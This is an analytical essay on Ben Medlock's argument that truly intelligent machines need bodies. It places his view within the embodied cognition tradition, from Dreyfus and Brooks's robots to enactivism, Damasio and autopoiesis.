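# Ben Medlock's embodiment argument and the embodied cognition tradition

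## What Medlock argues and whom he cites

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science which hold that the body beyond the brain helps shape thinking, or is even part of it. Critics of artificial intelligence have long appealed to embodiment, the dependence of thought on having a body, to challenge the assumption that intelligence is a kind of reasoning that a computer could do without a body.

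Ben Medlock, a computer scientist who co-founded the predictive-keyboard company SwiftKey, made a version of this case for general readers in the essay "The body is the missing link for truly intelligent machines". The magazine Aeon published it on 14 March 2017, according to Mind Matters' *SwiftKey Co-founder* (2020), and Asia Times (2017) reprinted it the following month. Medlock argued that most AI researchers were overlooking embodiment and that human-level AI was therefore a long way off.

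### SwiftKey and the Hawking system

Medlock came to the question as an engineer of language software. His Cambridge dissertation, *Investigating classification for natural language processing tasks* (2008), is about programs that sort text into categories. He worked on identifying topics, filtering spam, disguising sensitive references to real people and things, and "hedge classification", which means distinguishing speculative statements in scientific papers from plain assertions. For all four tasks he used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules.

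Medlock founded SwiftKey with Jon Reynolds. The career history in Bold.pro's *Dr. Ben Medlock* dates the founding to 2008, while the University of Cambridge's *Text prediction technology saves 100,000 years in mobile phone typing time* dates it to 2009. An early colleague, writing for the MIT Center for Civic Media, traces the product to an experiment in which Medlock downloaded large parts of the internet and used the Large Hadron Collider's computing grid to analyse the language in them before the collider was running. The keyboard reached Android phones in 2010.

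Medlock explained how the prediction works in NPR's *A Look At How Word Prediction Software Works* (2017). The crudest method counts the words a person has used before and offers the three most frequent, which gives an accuracy of around 10 percent. Counting only the words that followed the same context is more accurate. After "I love", for example, this method might suggest "you" or "chocolates". But people constantly write things they have never written in quite that way, so SwiftKey combined each user's history with statistics from many others. By the end of 2017 it could predict about a third of English words before the user began typing them, up from under a quarter four or five years earlier. Medlock hoped it would reach half, though he said the technology came nowhere near with creative language.

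SwiftKey's software was also part of the system that the physicist Stephen Hawking used to write and speak. Medlock writes in his essay that "we built" this system, which overstates SwiftKey's part. Intel (2014) describes an Intel system that took three years to develop and had SwiftKey's word prediction as one component. With it, Hawking typed fewer than 20 percent of his characters himself, and his typing speed doubled. Microsoft bought SwiftKey when the keyboard was on more than 300 million devices (Microsoft, 2016), and Medlock was still a manager at Microsoft when his essay appeared.

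### The argument in six steps

Medlock does not number his steps. Put in order, they run like this.

1. The "layered model of cognition" is wrong. This is Medlock's name for the view that conscious reasoning is a top layer, which engineers could build without the biology beneath it. He understands the appeal, since being conscious feels so different from having a heartbeat.
2. Symbolic AI failed outside simple worlds. From the 1950s researchers built systems that reasoned by applying explicit rules to symbols standing for things in the world. The method had some success in contrived settings such as SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's simulated world of blocks, and broke down where definitions were ambiguous.
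3. Machine learning does better, at a price. It combines simple features, such as pixels or letters, into more complex categories, and by 2017 it had surpassed people at lip reading and beaten them at Go. But it may need millions of examples, and it begins "from scratch" with each new problem.
4. Human intelligence grew out of cells and bodies that had to survive. Long before conscious minds existed, cells were taking in information about their surroundings and adapting to it. People therefore know the world as their needs as organisms reveal it to them.
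5. People bring rich bodily models to new problems. They can manage with few examples because body and brain have already done most of the work.
6. Human-level AI is therefore very far off. There is little hope of reaching it without giving algorithms "some kind of long-term, embodied relationship with their environment".

The support for these steps is uneven. Medlock argues for the second and third from the history of the field, briefly but with examples. He offers no separate defence of the first, so it rests on the fourth, which he hedges most. His evidence for the fourth is about cells. Mammals' immune systems duplicate stretches of DNA to make antibodies, and at least 43 percent of the human genome consists of DNA that can move from one place to another. He concedes that it is "a bit of a leap" from this to the intelligence of brains. He introduces the essay's central claim, that bodily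 survival in an uncertain world is the basis of human flexibility, with "I suspect". Part of his doctorate was on detecting such hedges, so he probably chose the wording carefully. He states the fifth step without hedging and supports it with an illustration (what comes to mind when a person thinks of a cat) but no experiment. He presents the sixth as a belief.

There is also a gap between the fourth step and the first. The layered model is a claim about what engineers could build, and a history of how evolution built human minds does not refute it. Reason might have grown out of bodily regulation and still be something a machine could copy without the body. Medlock's quotation from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio helps him here more than he acknowledges. Damasio wrote that nature built rationality on top of biological regulation, but also "from it and with it". "From" describes how reason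 evolved, but "with" means that reasoning still depends on the regulation of the body while it goes on, which the layered model cannot accommodate. Medlock concludes that "we think with our whole body", but apart from the quotation he gives no evidence for it.

Eight days after the essay came out, Bownds (2017), in *Is the body the missing link for truly intelligent machines?*, objected to the third step. He suggested that "from scratch each time" might not be correct for newer systems using deep reinforcement learning, a method in which neural networks learn from rewards. Medlock had partly anticipated this objection. He mentions "inductive transfer", using what a system learned on one task to learn another faster, and calls it an active and important line of research. He only doubts that it will capture anything as rich as a person's bodily models. His own keyboard also used prior learning,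 since a new user could draw on patterns that the software had already found in other people's writing. The software therefore did not start from scratch with each new user, though this is not inductive transfer in the full sense because the task stays the same.

Some theorists of embodiment want to do without inner models altogether, but Medlock does not reject representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something in the world and is used in reasoning about it. He objects to the idea that intelligence is simply a matter of symbols that depict the world "as it objectively is", and argues that the body supplies a better model. He went further a few months later when Patel interviewed him for *A Radical New Theory Could Change the Way We Build A.I*, saying that incoming sensory data only really matters when it violates the model's predictions.

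### Three claims under one word

Medlock never defines "embodiment", and he uses the word for three different claims:

- **Acting in the physical world.** Intelligence requires sensing the world and moving about in it.
- **Having an organism's needs.** Intelligence requires that something be at stake for the thinker, as survival is for a living thing.
- **Concepts formed from bodily experience.** What a person understands by a word, even an ordinary one, draws on what the body has seen, heard and felt.

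They can come apart. A warehouse robot acts in the physical world and has no needs. A bacterium has needs and, presumably, no concepts.

Medlock's essay shifts between different claims about embodiment. Its long passage on cells is about an organism's needs. Medlock then writes that "thanks to our needs as an organism" people carry rich models of the body in its environment, but he goes on to describe sensory memories of how an animal moves, how it sounds and how its claws feel, which belong to the claim about concepts. He gives no argument connecting the two claims, and it is hard to see why knowing the sound of a purr should depend on having to stay alive rather than on having ears. In the last sentence he shifts again, saying that AI would need a long-term embodied relationship with an environment. A durable robot with good sensors might have that without ever having been hungry, but if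 the claim about needs is right, the robot would still lack what matters.

Mind Matters related the essay to needs, arguing that machines are not alive and so want nothing, whereas even bacteria have an incentive not to starve. Speaking to Patel, Medlock himself stressed action. He began with the cell and defined intelligence as the ability to process data from the environment and then act in it. The machines he imagined would have bodies fitted with sensors, and would need to roam ("Movement is key") and have some awareness of themselves as separate from the rest of the world. His example was a self-driving car covered in a material that could feel slight touches. His description doesn't give the car anything to lose, and he had no clear answer on how to put the theory into practice.

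People who take embodiment seriously disagree about whether action alone is enough. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that having a body is not what it means to be embodied. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language, so training a machine to move may produce only a niche skill. Others hold that only a living body is enough. An exchange in The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* calls this "real meat" embodiment, and adds that not every proponent of embodiment goes that far. Some paragraphs of Medlock's text fit one view and some fit the other.

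Hawking is a problem for the simplest form of the claim about action. When Intel presented the new system, he was almost entirely paralysed and selected letters with a sensor on his cheek, yet he was still doing physics. So the claim has to be about how a mind develops over a life of acting, rather than how much it can move at a given moment. Medlock's phrase "long-term" allows that reading.

### Earlier statements, and the risk from AI

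Medlock had been working towards this position since at least 2014, though not consistently. In City A.M.'s *Meet the magical computing that puts the human into artificial intelligence*, published that autumn, he explained why machine learning was replacing hand-written rules. Nobody can write a manageable set of rules for translating one language into another, but software can learn from earlier translations. He then described an essay-marking program he had built during his doctoral research. He asked whether it matters that the program does not "understand" an essay as a person would, if it is demonstrably as reliable as a human examiner, and he left the question open. This fits poorly with the 2017 essay, in which he treats a person's sensory grasp of a concept as a large part of what machines are missing.

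The two can be reconciled by a distinction he drew a few months later. On 2 December 2014, the day Intel showed Hawking's new system, Hawking warned in a BBC interview that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Medlock replied in an article for VentureBeat, where he separated "narrow AI", which solves specific problems, from "full AI", which could outpace human development. An essay marker is narrow AI, and it may only need to be reliable. For full AI, he thought copying the brain's decision-making would not be enough, because the brain is part of a body that lives in the natural world. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would have to inhabit a "similarly complex 'body'" and interact with the world in meaningful ways.

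He added that this idea "is known as 'embodied cognition'", which is a loose use of the term. Embodied cognition is primarily a theory of how people and animals think, and treating it as a requirement for machines is a further step. Medlock named no theorist in support of the theory or that step. The VentureBeat version is also simpler than the later essay. In it, he argued that a machine needs a body to interact with the world, and he did not yet mention cells or survival.

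Medlock's view of the danger hardly changed. He told the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that people in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention, which he compared with earlier debates over atomic power and nanotechnology. But he also said that the field had a history of over-optimism, including Alan Turing's, and that talk of imminent full AI deserved "a big pinch of salt". In 2017 he again agreed with Hawking that the risks of rogue AI were serious, and again said that anything approaching human intelligence was very far away. The essay added embodiment as a reason for thinking so, and that reason would fail if a machine could match people without a body. It also applied only to machines of roughly human intelligence, and a system might do great harm without thinking like a person. Medlock worried about nearer problems too, among them data security and how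 a driverless car should choose between its passenger and a pedestrian. He told Patel there were ethical arguments for perhaps not building human-level systems at all.

His interests have since shifted towards the effects of AI on society. According to his profile in the Cambridge Better Futures Programme's 2025 cohort (*Ben Medlock*), he is studying inequality, ageing populations and the rise of populism, and looking for a framework to understand the "opportunity and danger" that advancing AI brings to these areas.

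### The people the essay names

Medlock names five people in the 2017 essay.

| Person | Work mentioned | What Medlock uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Winograd, computer scientist | SHRDLU, 1968–1970 | An example of symbolic AI succeeding in a simple world |
| John McPhee, writer | *Basin and Range*, 1981 | An image of how short human history is beside the Earth's |
| James Shapiro, biologist | An account of cells altering their own DNA, dated to 2005 | Support for the idea that cells act "intelligently" |
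| Antonio Damasio, neuroscientist | *Descartes' Error*, 1994 | Support for the idea that reason is built from and with bodily regulation |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | His communication system and his 2014 warning | Medlock's credentials at the start, the question of risk at the end |

Medlock draws on only Shapiro and Damasio for theory, and both come from the life sciences. He names none of the writers a reader of the embodiment literature would expect. He does not mention Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became symbolic AI's best-known critic, or Rodney Brooks, who built robots that worked without a central model of the world. He also does not mention Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, whose book *The Embodied Mind* brought biology and the study of experience together in 1991, or George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who traced abstract concepts back to bodily ones.

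Medlock shares ideas with all of them, but shared ideas are weak evidence of influence. He could have picked them up second-hand or arrived at them through the frustrations of language software. Showing influence would require a citation, an acknowledgement or some record of what he had read. The VentureBeat article shows that he knew the name of the field more than two years before the Aeon essay, and Bold.pro lists the philosophy of language and mind among his interests, but neither source connects him to a particular author or book.

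## Why symbols were not enough: Dreyfus and Brooks

SHRDLU, Medlock's example of symbolic AI, could do more than his brief mention suggests. Terry Winograd wrote the program at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program replied and moved coloured cubes, pyramids and boxes around a tabletop on a screen. The robot arm existed only on the screen. Winograd told Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that his program never controlled a real one.

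The sample conversation in *SHRDLU the Robot* begins with the user telling the program to pick up a big red block. A green cube was on top of the block, so the program had to move it first, and *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU* adds that it also had to find a free space for the cube. The user mentioned neither step. SHRDLU worked out both from stored facts about blocks, and could explain afterwards why it had done each thing.

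SHRDLU could do this because it had complete knowledge of a very small world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was also why the method could go no further. Dreyfus (2007) writes in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the programmer of a "micro-world" like SHRDLU's decides beforehand which few features could possibly be relevant. Researchers hoped to make their micro-worlds gradually more realistic and then join them together.

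In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, explained why they thought it hopeless for programmers to assemble everyday life from self-contained pieces. They distinguish a "universe", which is a set of connected facts, from a "world", such as business or the theatre. A world includes purposes, skills and practices, and it makes sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns. Physicists can study a small system by itself and add others later, but nobody could understand a sale without already knowing something about owning things, wanting things and keeping promises. So neither business nor a table of blocks is a self-contained piece that a programmer could build from.

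Winograd came to agree with much of this. He credited conversations with Dreyfus for his "complete shift of research direction" away from AI, and by 1988 he was teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. His book with Fernando Flores, *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), draws on Heidegger and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. In it he rejected the assumption that the intelligence of living things is similar in nature to the programs AI researchers write. When Vendelø asked how he had met Flores, Winograd began with a meeting where Francisco Varela, who later co-wrote *The Embodied Mind*, mentioned Flores. Medlock's own example is therefore linked, through Winograd, to several of the people he leaves out. There is no sign that Medlock looked into these links, and he does not use Winograd's change of mind, which would have helped his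 case.

### Dreyfus's argument from relevance

Dreyfus's first premise is that a program cannot store relevance as one more fact. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their functions would amount to common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. Recording what each object is for does not help much, because the statement that a hammer is for hammering leaves out the nails, the point of building things and the skill of swinging the hammer.

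One version of the difficulty is the frame problem. When something changes, a program has to determine which of its stored facts still hold and which it must update. If someone carries a cup of tea into another room, the tea moves with the cup, but the cup's colour and the price of tea stay the same. People do not check these facts one by one, but a program that reasons from a list of facts needs some way to identify which checks it can skip.

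The second premise concerns Minsky's 1973 proposal to store knowledge in "frames", descriptions of typical situations with the normal details already filled in. A frame for a child's birthday party might include presents and a cake. But a program has to recognise a situation as a birthday party before it can use the frame. If it needs another frame to do that, it needs a third to select the second, and so on without end.

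The third premise is that people escape this regress because bodily skill and need already make some things matter to them. In 1965 Dreyfus emphasized need. On his account, what counts as essential depends on a person's goals, which depend on their needs, and a need may begin as a vague dissatisfaction that becomes definite only when something relieves it. He mentioned in a footnote that the body might play a crucial role in intelligence, but declined to defend the idea there. By September 1967 he was defending it in the *Review of Metaphysics*, half a century before Medlock's essay.

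Dreyfus's later account of skill comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. People who learn their way around a city come to see it differently, as well as knowing more facts about it. A particular corner, for example, starts to look like the place to turn. On this view, people respond to a world already "organized in terms of their needs, interests, and bodily capacities", and do not select what is relevant from a list.

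The first two premises make a good case against programs that rely entirely on explicit descriptions, but they do not show that only a body can stop the regress. Any process that responds to a situation directly, without first looking up a rule about what matters, would stop it. Dreyfus needed a further argument to rule out a machine that works this way, and in the 1960s he was mostly arguing against programs that relied on explicit descriptions.

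### The horse race, and Papert's reply

Dreyfus's best-known illustration from 1965 was betting on a horse race. A machine could look at each horse's age, jockey and past performance, and might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, who keeps them at the "fringes of consciousness" without examining each one.

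Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, answered in an angry and often funny memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people lose bets too, because anyone who is not superhumanly quick-witted and well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". When Dreyfus criticised actual programs, he meant by intelligence what ordinary people have, but when he argued that machines could not be intelligent, he meant the ability to take account of anything whatever, which neither finite machines nor people have.

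Papert was also right to reject Dreyfus's argument about circularity in language. Dreyfus had written that each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet any schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. And he enjoyed reporting that Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, had lost to one at MIT.

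Papert's reply is weaker on the regress. He accepted that an intelligent robot would have to tell the essential from the accidental, and said that to do this it would need enough knowledge and some more elementary analytic skills. But Dreyfus was disputing that more knowledge could do this. Papert also noted that Dreyfus had given two explanations of what people have and computers lack, bodies and special ways of processing information, and chose to concentrate on the second. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, later wrote in a history of the field that the published answers to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged" his central objection.

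### From symbols to neural networks

By 1988 neural networks, a kind of machine that Dreyfus had not ruled out, were attracting a lot of interest. A neural network is a set of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right outputs, so nobody has to write down what matters. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this because it suggested that people too might act intelligently without a theory of the world in their heads. They thought Frank Rosenblatt, who built early networks in the 1950s, had been right that formalising the everyday world was hopeless.

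The brothers then raised another objection, about generalisation. A network has to group new cases with ones it has seen, but the examples alone do not determine which cases belong together. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number is double the last, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Most people find one continuation more natural, but a network that gives the other has made no logical error. Designers deal with this by limiting in advance the generalisations a network can make. This works for toy problems, but the brothers thought it gave the network only the designer's good sense about one context, which would not help it in the next.

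They concluded that a network that learned humanlike associations from its own experience would have to "share our needs, desires, and emotions and have a humanlike body", including a body's vulnerability to injury. Medlock reached a very similar conclusion 29 years later. Because theirs was already about machines that learn, he was not the first to extend the embodiment argument from symbolic AI to machine learning.

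The Dreyfus brothers asked how a network could arrive at the sensible generalisation, whereas Medlock asked why learning machines needed so many examples. The two questions are connected, because a learner that rules out most generalisations from the start needs fewer examples to choose among the rest. Medlock's "rich bodily models" would limit the generalisations a person considers, roughly as the designer's restrictions do for a network. He does not make this connection, but it suggests a clearer mechanism for his fifth step than his own example of thinking about a cat does.

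The brothers' conclusion was also limited to networks that learn from their own experiences rather than from associations a trainer specifies. A network might instead learn from people what is appropriate, without sharing their bodies. The brothers expected such a network to be stuck in the context its designer had in mind, which was reasonable in 1988. But this was a prediction about how far teaching could go, and the argument about relevance did not guarantee it.

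### Brooks's first robot

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion about symbols through engineering. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes earlier mobile robots such as Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route inside the model and then moved. Such robots were extremely slow even in rooms prepared for them, and most of the computing went into perception and building the model. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block during a run. The robot could not perceive the move as it happened, but might notice the change later if it affected the current task.

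Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, in which simple behaviours run in parallel and each connects sensors to action. His first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars and three layers of control, which Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, sets out:

- **Avoid.** Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is moving forward and something is right in front of it.
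- **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so this layer picks a random heading and adds it to the pushes from the obstacles.
- **Explore.** This layer looks for distant places and heads for them, using the measured movement of the wheels to follow its progress.

The layers need a way to settle conflicts. In the version Brooks described in 1990, a higher layer can tap into a wire that carries a lower layer's messages. When the higher layer sends a message, it blocks the lower layer's messages for two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, and its own message goes through instead. Brooks called this suppression. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one takes over again almost at once.

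Suppose that Allen is heading down a corridor when a person steps out ahead and to the left. The explore layer's heading, straight on, has suppressed the random one from the wander layer, and the robot adds it to the pushes calculated from its sonar readings. For illustration, let the pull down the corridor have a strength of 1, and let an object push with the same strength at one metre and a quarter of that strength at two metres. If the person is 45 degrees to the left, Allen turns about 12 degrees to the right at two metres and 67.5 degrees at one metre. The explore layer uses readings from the wheels to detect that the robot has gone off course and sends a corrected heading, which the robot again adds to the pushes. If the person steps directly in front, the reflex stops the robot without input from the explore layer. When the person leaves, the push disappears and Allen carries on.

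Allen never plans a route around the person or records where the person was. Brooks thought this avoided the frame problem, because a robot with no stored description of the corridor has no description to update. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, and the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". This approach could work with very little computing power. Two of his later robots, toy cars called Tom and Jerry, ran three layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects at a short distance, though no single behaviour contained an instruction to do so.

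### What evolution spent its time on

Brooks supported this approach with the dates of evolution. He put the first single-celled life at about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish at 550 million. He dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, writing to less than 5,000 years ago and expert knowledge to the last few centuries. On these dates, more than four-fifths of life's history passed before the first fish appeared. Brooks inferred that language and reason must be "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive. Those abilities had taken most of evolutionary history to develop, which he took as a sign that they were harder.

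Medlock makes the same contrast with an image from John McPhee, in which a person's outstretched arms stand for the whole of the Earth's history and one stroke of a nail file removes the human part. On Brooks's dates, the 2.5 million years of human existence would take up about a millimetre of a 1.8-metre arm span. Brooks used the timetable to estimate how hard each ability is to build, and so where an engineer should begin. Medlock instead uses the image to suggest that the conscious mind is a late outgrowth of bodies that had been adapting for billions of years, and that it still depends on them.

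Neither conclusion follows from the dates. Evolution has no goal of producing reason, so the time before reason appeared does not show how hard it was to evolve. A trait may appear late because nothing favoured it earlier, and it may then develop quickly because older parts are available for reuse. Brooks raised a rival reading, that symbols were the breakthrough and AI researchers could skip the earlier stages. He replied that robots with physical grounding performed better than symbolic ones. That was fair evidence about mobile robots, whose whole job is sensing and moving, but weak evidence about machines that prove theorems.

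The history of AI better supports part of the inference, that perception is harder than it looks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that by 1956 symbolic programs were solving puzzles and proving theorems in logic with relative ease, while early neural networks needed a huge amount of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. But the symbolic programs proved theorems without perceiving anything, which counts against the idea that perception is a necessary basis for the rest of intelligence. And if reason is as simple as Brooks said, an engineer might reasonably build it first.

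According to Brooks, Alan Turing thought in 1948 that learning languages would depend too much on sense organs and movement to be practical, and recommended games and code-breaking because they needed little contact with the outside world. This division suggests that the need for a body varies with the task, which is a more limited claim than Brooks's or Medlock's.

Brooks also warned that evolution builds on whatever worked before, so animals probably carry leftovers in their nervous systems, as they do in their digestive systems, and copying these "may be a distraction". Medlock draws on biology but gives no way to tell such leftovers from the parts a machine would need.

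### From insects to people

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that Brooks's method would lead from insect-like behaviour to human thought. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) concedes that someone doing a jigsaw puzzle may be guided mostly by looking at the shapes on the table, and so have much less need for a plan. But Kirsh thought that many activities need concepts. To have the concept of red, a creature has to find what red apples and red paint have in common, and be able to consider whether something else might be red too. It can then combine that concept with others, including to think about things that have not happened.

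Brooks estimated that 97 percent of human activity needed no conceptual thought. Kirsh replied that people constantly remember similar cases, take advice, imagine outcomes and second-guess each other. Conceptual thought can also be fast enough to guide action. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. Brooks's robot Allen can do none of these things, and it is hard to see how a fourth or fifth layer of the same sort would enable it to.

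In 2007, Dreyfus objected that Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks's robot Allen responds to an echo in the same way whatever is going on around it. People respond differently to someone in a corridor depending on whether that person is a stranger to walk past, a friend to greet or someone who needs help. Brooks's robots detected only the features their sensors had been built for, and they did not learn, so what was relevant to them never changed. Dreyfus compared them to ants. He thought it was a "first-step fallacy" to expect steady additions to lead to human intelligence, and quoted his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. His evidence was Cog, the humanoid robot Brooks's group began in the 1990s, which he said had failed to achieve any of its goals and was already in a museum.

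Brooks's robots were therefore in much the same position as SHRDLU, because in both cases a person had decided in advance what would be relevant. Winograd limited the facts that could matter by shrinking the program's world, and Brooks did so by restricting what the robot could sense. Brooks's solution was far better for getting down a corridor. But in a passage Dreyfus quotes, Brooks wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it", and wondered whether living systems had some necessary feature that artificial ones lacked.

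The case of Dreyfus and Brooks also shows how hard it is to prove influence. Dreyfus gave a talk on Heidegger in March 1986 at MIT's AI laboratory, where Brooks worked, and Brooks published his criticism of robots that plan from models the same year. Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but later said Dreyfus was right that the way people operate in the world is bound up with having a body. Although the two men knew of each other and published similar ideas, influence is still disputed. The only link between either of them and Medlock is that their ideas are similar.

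### Models in the head

Dreyfus, Brooks and Medlock all reject abstract reasoning as the starting point, but they disagree about what should replace it. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that the meaningful things people live among are "not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain". Brooks wanted robots to look at the world again instead of consulting a description of it, and his robot keeps looking because it remembers almost nothing. Medlock credits people with rich inner models that predict what they will sense. People can therefore ignore much of what their senses deliver, because the model already contains it.

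Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a representation. Kirsh observed that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with edges and other features of the world. If such signals count as representations, Brooks used representations too, and he himself referred to "the internal representation" of the sonar echoes when describing Allen. He opposed a general-purpose description of the world, made of symbols that the robot could combine and reason with. Medlock's bodily models are not obviously descriptions of that sort, since he contrasts them with symbols that depict the world objectively. But they do carry past experience over to new problems, which nothing in Allen could do.

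The word "layer" causes a similar confusion. Medlock rejects a layered model in which reason could stand without the layers below it, whereas in Brooks's robots every layer runs from sensing to action and the upper layers depend on the lower ones. Without the avoid layer, Allen's explore layer would steer the robot into obstacles. Brooks also criticised researchers who put a traditional reasoning system on top of a reactive robot, because he thought the reasoning system would still reach its limits, only a little later. He and Medlock agree on this point.

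Medlock's richer models create a problem that Brooks's robots avoid. The more a person's model contains, the more there is to search when a new problem comes up, so Dreyfus's question about how to find what is relevant applies again. Violated predictions partly answer it, since surprise is a reason to pay attention. But the exact pattern of leaves on a windy tree is unpredictable from one moment to the next, and hardly anyone needs to attend to it. Medlock's essay suggests that some surprises matter more than others because of the organism's needs, the same factor Dreyfus had named in 1965.

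## How an organism's needs shape its world: enactivism, Damasio and Shapiro

Medlock writes that people have the world only "as it is revealed to us", and he traces this to their needs as organisms. He could mean that the world has a fixed set of features and each species detects the few it can use. He could also mean, more radically, that an organism's own activity helps determine what features its world has.

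The biologist Jakob von Uexküll developed an early version of the idea, using the German word *Umwelt* for the world as one kind of animal perceives it and acts in it. His best-known example, from 1934, is the tick. A female tick waits on a plant until she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. She then lets go, and if she lands on something warm, she looks for a patch with little hair and starts to feed. The mammal's colour, shape and voice make no difference to her. The few signals she responds to matter because she needs blood. But butyric acid would exist without ticks, so the example does not show that she helps to make what she detects.

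Varela, Thompson and Rosch defended the more radical idea, which they called the enactive approach and which is now usually called enactivism, in *The Embodied Mind*. They defined enaction in two parts. Perception consists of perceptually guided action, and cognitive structures emerge from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that make such action possible. For example, a child reaching for a cup watches her hand and corrects the reach as she goes. On this account, the seeing is part of the reaching, and her idea of a cup grows out of many such reaches. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) adds that a creature brings forth its world through its own activity, and that this world is not a "prespecified, external realm" for its brain to represent.

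### The colour example

Colour was one of the book's central examples. Varela studied colour vision in birds, and Thompson recalls in *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction* that he wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject in Varela's laboratory while they worked on the book. With the biologist Adrian Palacios, they set out the argument at length in a paper reprinted in *Vision and Mind* (Noë and Thompson 2002).

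The human visual system compares signals from the eye in two channels, one running from red to green and the other from yellow to blue. This gives four basic hues and four kinds of mixture, such as orange, which is both reddish and yellowish. Goldfish have an extra dimension of colour vision, but only in bright light. If they have three such channels, they could see six basic hues, twelve kinds of two-hue mixture and eight kinds of three-hue mixture. Humans see no three-hue mixtures. The paper presents this as speculation about what goldfish experience, but it makes clear that they would not simply see finer shades of human colours.

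Thompson, Palacios and Varela then argue that colour cannot just be a physical property of surfaces. Physicists can measure how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects, but those measurements don't determine which hues are basic and which are mixtures, because that division depends on the animal. The researchers also reject the opposite view, that colours are only states of the nervous system. They say a biologist has to look at flowers as well as bees to explain why bees see ultraviolet. Many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that attract bees, and bees that can see the patterns find food. The researchers conclude that bees' eyes and the colours of flowers evolved together, each partly shaping the other.

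The half of this story in which bees' eyes adapted to flowers is doubtful. Lars Chittka (1996), in *Does Bee Color Vision Predate the Evolution of Flower Color?*, compared insects with their relatives and concluded that insects' ancestors had ultraviolet, blue and green receptors long before there were flowers. Flowers seem to have adapted to insects' eyes much more than the other way round, so bees and other pollinators still helped to produce the meadow they now see. But someone who believes in a fixed external world can accept this, because a petal reflects ultraviolet whether or not a bee is looking. The example makes a strong case that an animal's body determines which physical differences matter to it and how it groups them, but it doesn't establish that there is no independent world to represent.

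The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini raised a similar worry in the comments on *The Enactive Approach*, Thompson's post on The Brains Blog. He wrote that talk of bringing forth a world sounded like either idealism, the view that reality depends on minds, or a confusion between the world and an animal's representation of it. Thompson denied both and compared an animal's world to a biological niche, which is real but cannot be described without mentioning the animal that lives in it.

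### From the cell to the mind

Thompson illustrates such a niche with a bacterium swimming towards food. The argument depends on autopoiesis, a term that Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana used for the way a living system continually produces the parts and boundary that keep it alive.

A single cell shows how this works. Its membrane holds together the molecules that take part in its chemical reactions. Without the membrane, they would drift apart and the reactions would slow or stop. The membrane decays, and the reactions produce the material to repair it, so the membrane and the reactions depend on each other. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not build a boundary that controls what goes in and out.

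Each of these processes would stop without the others, so the cell is always at risk of dying. It needs energy and materials from outside, so some molecules have a significance for it that their chemistry alone does not give them. Bacteria swim towards sugar and away from heavy metals. Sugar is food only for a cell that can use it, although its chemical structure is the same whether or not bacteria exist. Thompson can therefore explain where the difference between good and bad comes from without supposing that the bacterium thinks about it. His account links survival to meaning, which Medlock's essay does not do.

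*Mind in Life* goes much further. "Where there is life there is mind," Thompson writes, and the self-organisation of minds is an "enriched version" of the self-organisation of living things. His claim depends heavily on the word "enriched", because keeping a chemical balance is very different from remembering a conversation or considering what might happen tomorrow. Calling both "cognition" does not explain how one developed into the other. Medlock's conclusion about machines requires that everything with a mind is alive, which does not follow even if every living thing has a mind of some sort.

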